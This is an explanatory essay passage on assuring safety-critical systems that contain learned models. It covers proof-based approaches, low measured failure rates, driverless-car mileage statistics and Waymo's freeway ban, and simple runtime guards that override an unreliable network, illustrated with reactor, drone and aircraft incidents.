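*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) is more optimistic about proof. It proposes an approach with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

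For the chemical plant, the world model would describe how the pressure responds to the pumps and the valve, and how inaccurate the sensor can be. The specification might require the pressure to stay below the level at which the tank bursts. The verifier would have to prove that the network keeps the pressure below that level, or that the chance of failure is under some limit. The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what the pumps will do, because it can allow for everything they might plausibly do.

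The programme addresses part of the argument from understanding, because people would need to understand the tank and the proof checker but not the network's weights. The proof is also about what happens to the tank rather than about single outputs of the network, so it avoids the weakness of the ACAS Xu properties.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the programme "speculative" in a single sentence, without a detailed argument, but another part of their report suggests a reason for doubt. They write that many of the worst recent failures came from unexpected interactions between components that each worked as required, often because engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. Anyone who builds a world model must also draw such a boundary. A proof about the tank would be worthless if the model left out a pipe through which a neighbouring process could raise the pressure.

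The verification competition already includes a small version of the idea. In one set of problems, a network controls a small drone that moves in two dimensions, and the task is to prove or disprove that the drone's motion is stable. Two tools settled all 80 problems, proving stability in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. But the world model in these problems is a small neural network trained to imitate the physics of a drone. The proofs apply to a real drone only if the imitation is good enough, and the verifier doesn't check that.

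AI will probably make proofs much easier to produce, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries suggests. Writing the world model and the specification is harder to automate, because someone still has to judge whether they match reality. For a drone or a tank, engineers can compare a few equations with measurements. For a car in a city, the world model would have to connect the camera's pixels with the people in the street, so its builders would need the definition of a pedestrian that nobody has been able to write.

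## Can a low measured failure rate take the place of perfection?

An assessor who can't prove that a learned model is free of faults can instead try to show that its faults almost never cause a failure. For many purposes that would be good enough, because a fault that causes one failure in a million years hardly matters.

### Close enough to perfect

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in a paper on safety systems with two separate components, call a component "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is so small that it is practically equivalent to a perfect one. For example, it might have only a small chance of failing in the whole life of the system, or of the whole fleet if there are many copies. If "small" means 1%, the pfd can be at most about

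0.01 / number of demands in the lifetime

For example, a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻⁴. The car model that Bertolino and Strigini considered, with three billion trips in total, would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per trip.

The valve program with the single-byte fault fails on one demand in a million. If the pressure in the tank exceeds the limit 100 times in the plant's life, the program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever failing there. It is therefore quasi-perfect at that plant, though certainly not perfect. But if its makers sell it to 100,000 such plants, they should expect about ten failures in total.

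An adversarial example disproves a claim that a learned model is perfect, but not a claim that it is quasi-perfect, as long as such inputs are rare enough in operation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, agree with earlier researchers that nobody can realistically confirm that a network has no adversarial examples, and that it is enough to show that their probability is below a required limit.

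Under a uniform prior, showing this with 99% confidence by testing alone requires a failure-free test run about 460 times as long as the lifetime it is meant to cover. That is about 46,000 simulated demands for the reactor, which may be feasible, and 1.4 trillion trips for the car model.

### Adding up errors cell by cell

The simplest way to measure a network's failure rate is to run it on a random sample of realistic inputs and count the errors. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that also uses information about how the network behaves near each sampled input.

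They divide the space of possible inputs into cells, each so small that every input in it has the same right answer. In common image sets, two images with different right answers differ by several times more than the changes that attackers usually make, so such cells should exist. The assessor runs the network on random inputs from a cell to estimate its error rate there, and uses operational data to estimate how likely the next input is to fall in that cell. The overall error rate is then

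Σ (cell's share of the operational profile × error rate in the cell)

This is the formula for the pfd from earlier, with cells in place of single inputs.

Real cells are tiny, but three large ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a demand on the railway-crossing network is an obstacle on the track as a train approaches, and the network misses more obstacles in bad weather.

| Weather | Share of demands | Share of obstacles missed | Misses per million demands |
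|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.001% | 9 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.01% | 9 |
| Fog | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 0.0118% | 118 |

Now suppose the railway installs the same network in a valley where 10% of demands occur in fog, 9% in rain and 81% in clear weather. It will miss about 1,017 obstacles per million demands, almost nine times as many as at the first crossing. If the railway stops all trains at the first crossing in fog, only the 18 misses in clear weather and rain remain. Engineers would call this removing fog from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

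Zhao and colleagues tried their method on a simple network that sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated an error rate of 0.49%. The unweighted average over all cells was lower, at 0.30%, because the network made most of its errors in a part of the square where inputs were common.

For images, there are far too many cells to examine them all, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each CIFAR-10 image to 16 numbers and examined the 23,000 most common cells. They estimated that their network would misclassify about 23% of inputs, compared with 8.5% of the ordinary test images.

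An assessor using this method must know the operational profile, but developers often collect training images in equal numbers for each category instead of in realistic proportions. A more worrying problem is that when nobody has data for a cell, the method treats the network's most common answer there as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the method records an error rate of zero. The researchers admit that this is a strong assumption and suggest that people may need to label inputs from the worst regions.

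The profile can also help developers improve a network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that developers should look for the adversarial examples most likely to occur in operation, since removing the others does little for reliability.

### Five people out of 22

A network can fail much more often in rare conditions than it does on average. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a network that detects people in real photographs taken from cars. The network found 65% of the people overall and 65% of those in clear daylight, but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The test included more than 24,000 people, so those 22 hardly affected the overall rate.

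Twenty-two cases in fog are also a weak test. A network that misses 10% of people in fog would have about a one in ten chance of finding all 22, and an assessor might then conclude that it works well in fog. At the railway crossing, fog accounted for most of the misses but only 1% of the demands, so a random sample would contain little evidence about the conditions in which most misses occur.

Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate and its uncertainty separately for each combination of weather and light. When they combined these estimates, the overall detection rate was still 65%, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as large as when they pooled all the data. Engineers can use the separate estimates to decide where to collect more data and in which conditions not to use the network.

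### Twelve chances to see a sign

The acceptable error rate for a learned component depends on how the rest of the system uses its output. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) calculates an acceptable rate for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and it warns the pilots if they are approaching one. It can also brake, but the calculation covers only the warning. A safety analysis limits the learned component to 2 missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations.

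The network has time to examine 12 images of a sign before the aircraft gets too close to stop safely. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, so it misses the sign only if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability m, and the images are independent, then

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

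where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For m = 0.1 the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The highest value of m that still meets the limit is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most one image in ten. About 26,400 independent test images are enough to measure its miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% risk of a larger error.

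A network that misses one image in ten cannot be perfect, but by this calculation it could meet a numerical safety target, and a few weeks of testing might show that it does.

Pai defends the assumption that the images are independent, but independence seems doubtful for 12 pictures of the same sign taken within seconds of each other. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. The miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.09%, which no tester would notice. But the system now misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit.

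The target is also lenient. The analysis treats a missing warning as a minor failure because the pilots should see the sign themselves. Aviation rules allow a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours, a million times as often as a catastrophic one.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Driverless cars have a much stricter target, since their failures can kill people directly. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the RAND method requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would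 have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover the distance.

Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, there would be about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with the safer cars, a difference barely large enough to rule out luck.

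Zhao and colleagues repeated the first calculation with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which lets an assessor count other evidence, such as the verification of simple backup systems. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. For slower vehicles on restricted sites, where the target might be one failure in 1,000 miles, an assessor with strong prior confidence may need fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure.

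A single death, like that of the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, makes this much harder. By the same formula, the assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death would need about 1.6 billion with one. The assessor has stated only that the cars are probably at least 100 times safer than people. In the worst case consistent with that statement, cars that meet that standard are almost incapable of killing anyone, so a death is very strong evidence that these cars don't meet it.

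Makers also change their software while they test it. Suppose the first version has driven its required 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure an update is no less safe. The new version then needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the first version did. The update can need more miles because the assessor had a strong belief about the first version's safety but has only a comparison to go on for the second.

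Failure-free operation also counts for much less as evidence when the conditions change, even if the software stays the same. In the example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions can replace only about 120 under the new ones.

Even an accurate count of failures can mislead an assessor who doesn't know what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail either by intervening when the car is driving safely or by doing nothing when the car is in danger. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who distinguishes between the two kinds of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to be as confident as before.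 An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred would ask for about a thousandth as many and believe this was cautious. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two mistakes, no number of further successes is enough.

The figures in these examples are illustrative, and no regulator has asked for ten trillion decisions. But the examples suggest that crash statistics need to include details of each failure, and that an assessor should be suspicious of any "conservative" estimate based only on a total.

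### Waymo's 270 million miles

The robotaxi company Waymo now has about as much driving experience as RAND asked for. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, in slightly fewer crashes, and about a 5% chance of having none. So even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the record would only just support 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as people in this respect. With one death, it would fall well short, because human drivers would have about a 21% chance of having one or none. The benchmark is also rough because it is old and covers all US roads, including rural highways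 far from the cities where Waymo operates.

Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so the 82% figure is far less likely to be due to luck. It is probably good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets, although the company did the analysis itself and the result depends on which drivers Waymo chose for comparison. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which may have different causes, and about roads where the cars have driven little.

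One such gap became public on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where it considered them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in the other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's (2026) *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

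Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Potter notes that the November ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped the company's freeway rides in California.

All of this is consistent with the 82% figure. Freeway construction zones probably account for a tiny share of Waymo's miles, so the cars could handle them badly and still have an excellent average, just as the railway-crossing network could do well overall and fail in fog. The first dangerous mistake in a construction zone would have disproved a claim that the cars drive perfectly, but the claim that they have fewer crashes than people is still plausible.

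The regulator nevertheless had a good reason not to rely on the average. Human drivers make different mistakes, so one driver's error is weak evidence of how the next will drive. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so if one drives into a construction zone, others are likely to do the same until someone fixes the software.

### Rare cases without end

Construction zones are common enough for a maker to find the problem and work on it. Koopman, the critic of bootstrapping, argues that rare situations are a harder problem for driverless cars, because there are so many kinds that developers will keep meeting new ones no matter how many they have already dealt with.

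Suppose a fleet has one dangerous failure in a million miles, and these failures have ten possible causes, each occurring once in ten million miles. After 100 million miles, the developers have probably seen every cause several times and can fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 possible causes, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the fleet still has about 100 failures in 100 million miles, but almost every one has a different cause. Fixing all 100 causes reduces the failure rate by only 0.1%.

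If the real world is more like the second case, no driverless car is likely to be perfect, and makers can't expect to reach a very low failure rate by fixing each failure as it happens. But the measured rate, which is one failure in a million miles in both examples, is still meaningful because it covers all the rare cases together, even those nobody has thought of. It becomes misleading if unfamiliar situations are more common than they were during the tests, for instance because the cars move to a new city.

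Human drivers meet rare situations too, and they also crash in ordinary ones. So it may be more reasonable to ask whether driverless cars do better than people, rather than whether they are perfect. Dong and colleagues suggest borrowing an existing regulatory principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as what it replaces. If driverless cars really would prevent 82% of injury crashes, keeping them off the road until they were perfect would mean many more injuries in the meantime.

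This seems a strong argument for cars, though an overall injury rate may not show who bears the risk. A fleet that injures fewer people in total might still endanger road workers more than human drivers do.

The argument for accepting a low measured failure rate is weaker for the jobs that first led engineers to look for perfection. At 30 miles an hour, the 2013 death rate from human driving corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 300 times the rate that aviation rules allow for one catastrophic failure condition. A learned model controlling an airliner would also have to match the record of conventional flight-control software, not that of human drivers.

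## How does a simple guard make up for an imperfect learned model?

Even if nobody can show that a learned model is perfect, or that it fails rarely enough, engineers may be able to stop its failures from hurting anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three strategies for making systems dependable. Engineers can avoid faults by designing and checking a system so thoroughly that few or none remain. They can tolerate faults by detecting that a component has gone wrong and correcting the effects in time. Or they can manage failures by bringing a failing system to a safe state, as when a faulty train stops and the railway takes it out of service.

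Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that avoiding faults can be the main strategy for learned models, so they recommend tolerating faults instead. They contrast two attitudes to AI safety. People with a "trustworthiness" perspective try to justify confidence in the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning and testing. People with a "dependability" perspective trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they can check thoroughly. Many projects do some of both. The dependability perspective is older than modern AI, since engineers have long used it for bought-in software whose quality they couldn't establish.

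A *guard* is a component that checks another component at runtime and can override it. Suppose the chemical plant installs a learned model that reads 40 sensors and opens the relief valve when the readings suggest trouble. As a guard, the plant adds a valve program, written from scratch, that opens the valve whenever the pressure is over 8 bar. The valve opens if either the model or the guard signals it to. Engineers call the two components *channels* and the arrangement *one-out-of-two*, because one working channel is enough to open the valve.

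### From two modest claims to a strong one

Let pA be the probability that the learned model, channel A, fails on a random demand. Let pB be the probability that the guard, channel B, is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby derive a limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of the whole system, in four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail on it.
2. A perfect guard never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
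3. An imperfect guard would probably still handle many of the demands that A gets wrong. To be cautious, assume that it handles none of them. The system then fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand comes next. For someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing more about whether A will fail on that demand. The probability of both is therefore the product of the two.

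So

system pfd ≤ pA × pB

If 100,000 plants use this arrangement and one guard in 100 is imperfect, about 1,000 plants have an imperfect guard. If the model fails on one demand in 1,000 and each plant has one demand, the model fails at about 100 of the 100,000 plants. These failures are unrelated to which guards are imperfect, so on average one plant has both problems. The valve could stay shut only at a plant with both.

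This doesn't work if the guard is so complex that its makers can claim only a low pfd. Suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, perhaps because several pumps surge together. Each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and on none of the others, so each has a pfd of 10⁻³. Even if the channels fail independently on hard demands, both fail on 1% of them, so the system's pfd is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying the two pfds would give.

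The general formula for two such channels is

system pfd = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

where θA and θB describe how likely each channel is to fail on each demand. The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the two tend to have trouble with the same demands. For real systems hardly anyone knows it. Hard demands don't undermine the limit of pA × pB, because that calculation already assumes that an imperfect guard fails every time the model does.

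Even when both channels are fallible, an assessor can still put an upper bound on the pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd). *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) considers two channels that each have a pfd of 10⁻³. If the assessor is 90% sure that the channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent, the worst-case pfd for the pair is about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, it falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

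Stricter targets take far more testing. Suppose the channels have pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and the target for the pair is 10⁻⁶. An assessor with 10% doubt about independence needs 43,667 demands without a system failure, while one with 1% doubt needs 1,055. If the guard could be perfect, the assessor doesn't need this kind of belief about how failures coincide.

### Faults that both channels share

If both channels at the plant read the same pressure sensor and it sticks at 7 bar, the guard will leave the valve shut however good its code is. The same happens if the engineers chose the wrong limit for the tank. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such common-cause failures by adding a probability C that both channels are certain to fail:

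system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They use 10⁻⁵ for C, although they think assessors could plausibly put it as low as 10⁻⁷ for a well-separated system. Many British assessors refuse to accept claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and guidance for British nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common causes. The higher figure also allows for possible links between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels. An assessor who sees the main channel fail in tests may start to wonder whether the engineers understood the plant, and so lose confidence in the guard as well.

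In their example, the main channel is conventional software with a pfd of 10⁻³, and the guard has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The limit is

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ (leaving out the factor 1 − C, which makes almost no difference), and half of this comes from C. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, repeats the calculation with a guard that is ten times less likely to be imperfect, and the total only falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With C at 10⁻⁵, no guard could support a claim as low as the 10⁻⁷ required of the two protection systems at Sizewell B.

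### A learned model as the main channel

The derivation still holds if channel A is not conventional software and nobody understands how it works. The assessor needs only a credible estimate of its pfd, which need not be very low. Starting from a uniform prior, about 460 realistic demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻². The table shows the limits for several combinations, with C fixed at 10⁻⁵.

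| Main channel | Its pfd | Probability that the guard is imperfect | Limit on the system's pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learned model | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Learned model | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learned model under attack | 1 | 10⁻² | about 10⁻² |
| Learned model under attack | 1 | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ |

A model that fails ten times as often as the conventional software needs a guard that is ten times less likely to be imperfect. For a program of a few lines with a formal proof, a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection seems plausible and is well within the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible.

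The rows for a model under attack assume that an attacker can make the model fail on every demand. The attacker chooses the demands, so the model's pfd on random demands is irrelevant and safety depends entirely on the guard. The system's pfd is still no worse than about one in 1,000 with the better guard. This addresses much of the concern about adversarial examples, provided that the attacker can't also deceive the guard's sensor.

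Over a long life, a probably perfect guard contributes even more than these figures indicate. Suppose the model fails on one demand in 100 and the guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Over 10,000 demands, the model will fail about 100 times. If the guard is perfect, it catches all of these failures, so the probability that the system ever fails is at most one in 1,000, leaving common causes aside. A system that simply had a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would have almost a 10% chance of failing at least once over the same period.

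Developers can also retrain the model without redoing the proof about the guard, as long as the guard doesn't depend on the model. They do have to measure the new model's pfd.

Many learned models control something continuously, such as a drone, rather than acting only on demand. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to guards that monitor a continuous controller. Leaving aside mechanisms that the controller and guard share, the rate of dangerous failures is at most the controller's own rate multiplied by the probability that the guard is imperfect. If a learned autopilot breaks a safety limit once in 1,000 hours, and its guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the rate of dangerous failures is at most one in a million hours. That rate might be acceptable for a small drone over farmland, but it is a thousand times too high for an airliner.

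Aviation guidelines already allow a similar design. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system that needs the highest level of assurance, Level A, can combine a main channel developed to Level C with a monitor developed to Level A.

### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly. They might be 95% confident that the main channel's pfd is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that the guard's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, prove that such assessors can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below the product of the two bounds, 10⁻⁷. The confidence drops to 90% because the two 5% doubts are added together.

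The product can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of the two claims is false. Each has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, no matter how the assessor's doubts about the two channels are related.

Because the doubts add, an assessor who wants 99% confidence in the system must have less than 1% doubt about both channels combined. The rule also doesn't limit how likely the system is to fail if the claims are false. In the worst case, both claims are false together, the main channel fails on every demand and the guard is certainly imperfect. This has a 5% chance, so the same beliefs are compatible with an average pfd of about 0.05. If the assessor is also certain that the main channel's pfd is below 10⁻³ and the guard's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻¹, the average can't exceed about 10⁻⁵. Loose limits that the assessor is certain of can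 therefore be more useful than a tighter claim that is open to doubt.

### The cost of false alarms

A guard can also fail by acting when nothing is wrong. It could make this mistake at any reading, whereas it can miss a demand only when one occurs. The guard at the chemical plant reads the pressure ten times a second, or about 315 million times a year. If it wrongly opened the valve on one reading in a million, it would do so almost every day.

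How much a false alarm matters depends on what the guard does. If the guard only alerts an operator, an occasional false alarm is a nuisance. A false alarm that shuts down a reactor costs a lot of money, and one in the air can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a one in 1,000 chance of imperfection is low enough for a guard to greatly reduce the risk of missed hazards. When a false alarm would have serious consequences, though, the probability that the guard could ever raise one may have to be as low as one in a million. Assessors can relax this requirement if testing shows that even an imperfect guard would rarely raise a false alarm.

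American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, shows how much harm a guard can do while meeting its requirements. In May 1997 the aircraft stalled repeatedly as its pilots fought to recover. A monitor checking data on one of the aircraft's electronic networks treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a network fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays.

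The monitor did exactly what its designers intended, so better code or a proof would not have helped. Implausible data are a poor sign of a faulty network. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the link between a sign and the event it stands for should not be called "perfect", because the sign works better on some occasions than on others. Engineers have to measure how reliable the sign is, and making a guard nearly perfect does little good if it checks for the wrong thing.

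Nuclear plants make interventions less disruptive by adding a layer between the control system and the emergency shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this layer as a "limitation" system that nudges the plant back within safe limits while it keeps running. The shutdown system still provides the assurance, but it has to act less often.

### The A340 that ran short of fuel

Engineers can also make the opposite mistake, so that a guard doesn't trigger during an emergency. This happened on the Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong in February 2005, when a fuel computer stopped sending commands to the pumps. *Aircraft Accident Report No 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, found that automatic fuel transfer stopped almost eight hours before the first engine lost power. The screen still showed the correct total of fuel on board, but nothing warned the crew that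 much of it could no longer reach the engines.

One engine ran down completely. A second began to lose power a few minutes later, but recovered when the pilots opened valves that connected the tanks. (Littlewood and Rushby write that both engines "flamed out".) The aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines, and none of the 293 passengers and 18 crew were hurt, according to AAIB (2005).

The separate unit that monitored the fuel levels was a guard of sorts, but the warning computers ignored it because one of the two main fuel computers was still producing output. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to prevent false alarms, because the main computers had more sensor data and could estimate the fuel level more accurately. The rule created a common cause of failure by making the guard's alarm depend on the health of the computers it was supposed to back up.

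False alarms may have played a part on the ground as well. The investigators found that fault messages from the fuel computers were common, often because two processes inside a computer ran on unsynchronised clocks and disagreed. The usual response was to reset the computer and run a self-test. The crew had successfully reset both computers before leaving Hong Kong.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a guard should check claims from the safety case for the whole system, not the requirements of individual components, because the faults are often in those requirements. A safety case for the fuel system would surely include a claim about how the fuel should be spread among the tanks. A guard that checked this claim could have raised the alarm hours before any engine was in danger, probably with few false alarms.

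The AAIB recommended that the low-fuel signal always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the other computers. It also found that European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on light aircraft and helicopters but not on large airliners, and recommended extending the requirement to them.

Checking the whole system suits learned models because engineers who can't fully specify a network can often still write down what must not happen to the system, such as the pressure in a tank staying above 8 bar.

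### Guards in use and on trial

Engineers have built such guards for several decades, mostly around conventional software or human pilots. The ones in the table don't use machine learning.

| Guard | What it checks | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | Whether a simple controller could still recover from the present state | The simple controller |
| ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft | Whether the aircraft is within limits set in advance | A recovery function, such as a safe landing |
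| Geofence | Whether the aircraft will stay inside its permitted airspace | A conventional guidance system |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Whether the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which it can avoid the ground | An autopilot that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up |
| Hybrid version of ACAS Xu | Whether developers have verified the network for the present situation | Part of the original lookup table |

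Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In demonstrations, it kept a pendulum balanced upright while people deliberately loaded faulty controllers. The guard calculates the set of states from which the simple controller can still recover, and switches to it before the system leaves that set, without checking whether the complex controller is working properly. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the older Boeing 747's.

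The arithmetic is easy to follow for a geofence. Suppose a drone flies toward the edge of its permitted area at speed v, the guard takes t seconds to react, and the drone can brake at a rate a. The guard must act while the distance to the edge is still at least

v × t + v² / 2a

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs 17.5 metres. A guard that only checked whether the drone had crossed the edge would always act too late. The guard can calculate the stopping distance from just the drone's position, its speed and some knowledge of its braking, so Bloomfield and Rushby use a geofence as their example of a guard that engineers can fully assure with conventional methods.

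ASTM F3269 describes how to put safe limits on the behaviour of an unmanned aircraft that contains "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned model as such a function. The company's engineers can't trace a network's code back to requirements, as aviation standards expect, so they accept that the network may behave unexpectedly and use monitors and a switch to keep this from affecting safety. Ideally, they would prove that the monitors and the switch work correctly, which is much easier than proving anything about the network.

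Automatic ground-collision avoidance has the best record in service. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up only when an alert pilot would already have done so, so it seldom interferes with normal flying. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness in hard turns. These aircraft have human pilots, but the system checks only the flight path and the terrain, so the same check could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

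Guards around neural networks are newer. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, studied a network that flies an aircraft in formation, with guards that prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. They derived the guards' limits from a hazard analysis of the whole system, much as Littlewood and Rushby recommend. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes networks that learned by trial and error to inspect a spacecraft. In a demonstration, drones stood in for the spacecraft while a guard enforced safety. Ancel (2024) reports NASA flight tests of safety functions for drones over cities. These functions run separately from the drone's unassured autopilot, estimate the risk during the flight and can trigger an emergency action automatically or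 through the pilot.

ACAS Xu's networks are compressed copies of a large lookup table, so the table is an obvious fallback. In 2021 Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses a network wherever they could verify that its advice agrees with the table, and keeps the relevant part of the table for all other situations. The hybrid is still only as safe as the table, but it makes the 47 counterexamples that verifiers found in the ACAS Xu networks manageable, at least for faults in single pieces of advice, because developers can locate the regions where a network is wrong or unverified and use the table there instead.

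The trials with neural networks show that engineers can build such guards and that the guards can take over in flight. But a few hours of flying provide very weak evidence about rare failures, so confidence in them has to come mainly from the guards' simplicity and from proofs.

### When a guard is enough

A guard needs a safe state that the system can reach in time. A reactor can shut down and a train can stop, but an airliner over the ocean has to keep flying, so its guard can only hand control to something else that must also work, such as a backup controller or the pilots.

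The guard must also be simple enough for a credible claim of possible perfection. Littlewood and Povyakalo stress that their results don't apply if both channels are so complex that assessors can claim only a low pfd for each, which they think is true of many control and guidance systems. A "quasi-perfect" guard, one that almost never fails, would probably do. Zhao and colleagues have extended the two-channel result to such a guard, which can add no more than its own tiny pfd to the total.

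The guard and the learned model have to be separate in practice. If they run on the same computer and the model uses up all the processing time, the guard may act too late. If both read the same sensor, they share its faults. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend guards wherever feasible, because they reduce how much the learned model has to be trusted, but warn against assuming that different components fail independently.

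It helps if the guard monitors the hazard rather than the model. In the textbook chapter's version of Littlewood and Rushby's method, the simple channel takes over only when the main one fails dangerously, so the method requires a perfect way to tell whether the main channel is working properly. That is hard to achieve when the main channel is a neural network, which can give wrong answers with high confidence. The guard at the chemical plant doesn't need this check, because it opens the valve at 8 bar whether or not the model is working properly.

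Above all, the guard must be able to detect the hazard with conventional sensors and software. Pressure, height and position are easy to measure. Engineers can sometimes change the job so that the hazard is easy to detect too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which would need to recognise pedestrians on an ordinary road but not on an isolated track. A railway crossing can't be isolated from the public, so a guard there would have to detect a child on the track as reliably as the valve program detects a pressure of 8 bar.

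## What if the guard must also rely on a learned model?

A guard needs a camera or a similar sensor to detect a child on a railway crossing, and learned models are by far the best tools for interpreting the images. But a guard that uses a learned model may have the same kinds of fault as the model it checks.

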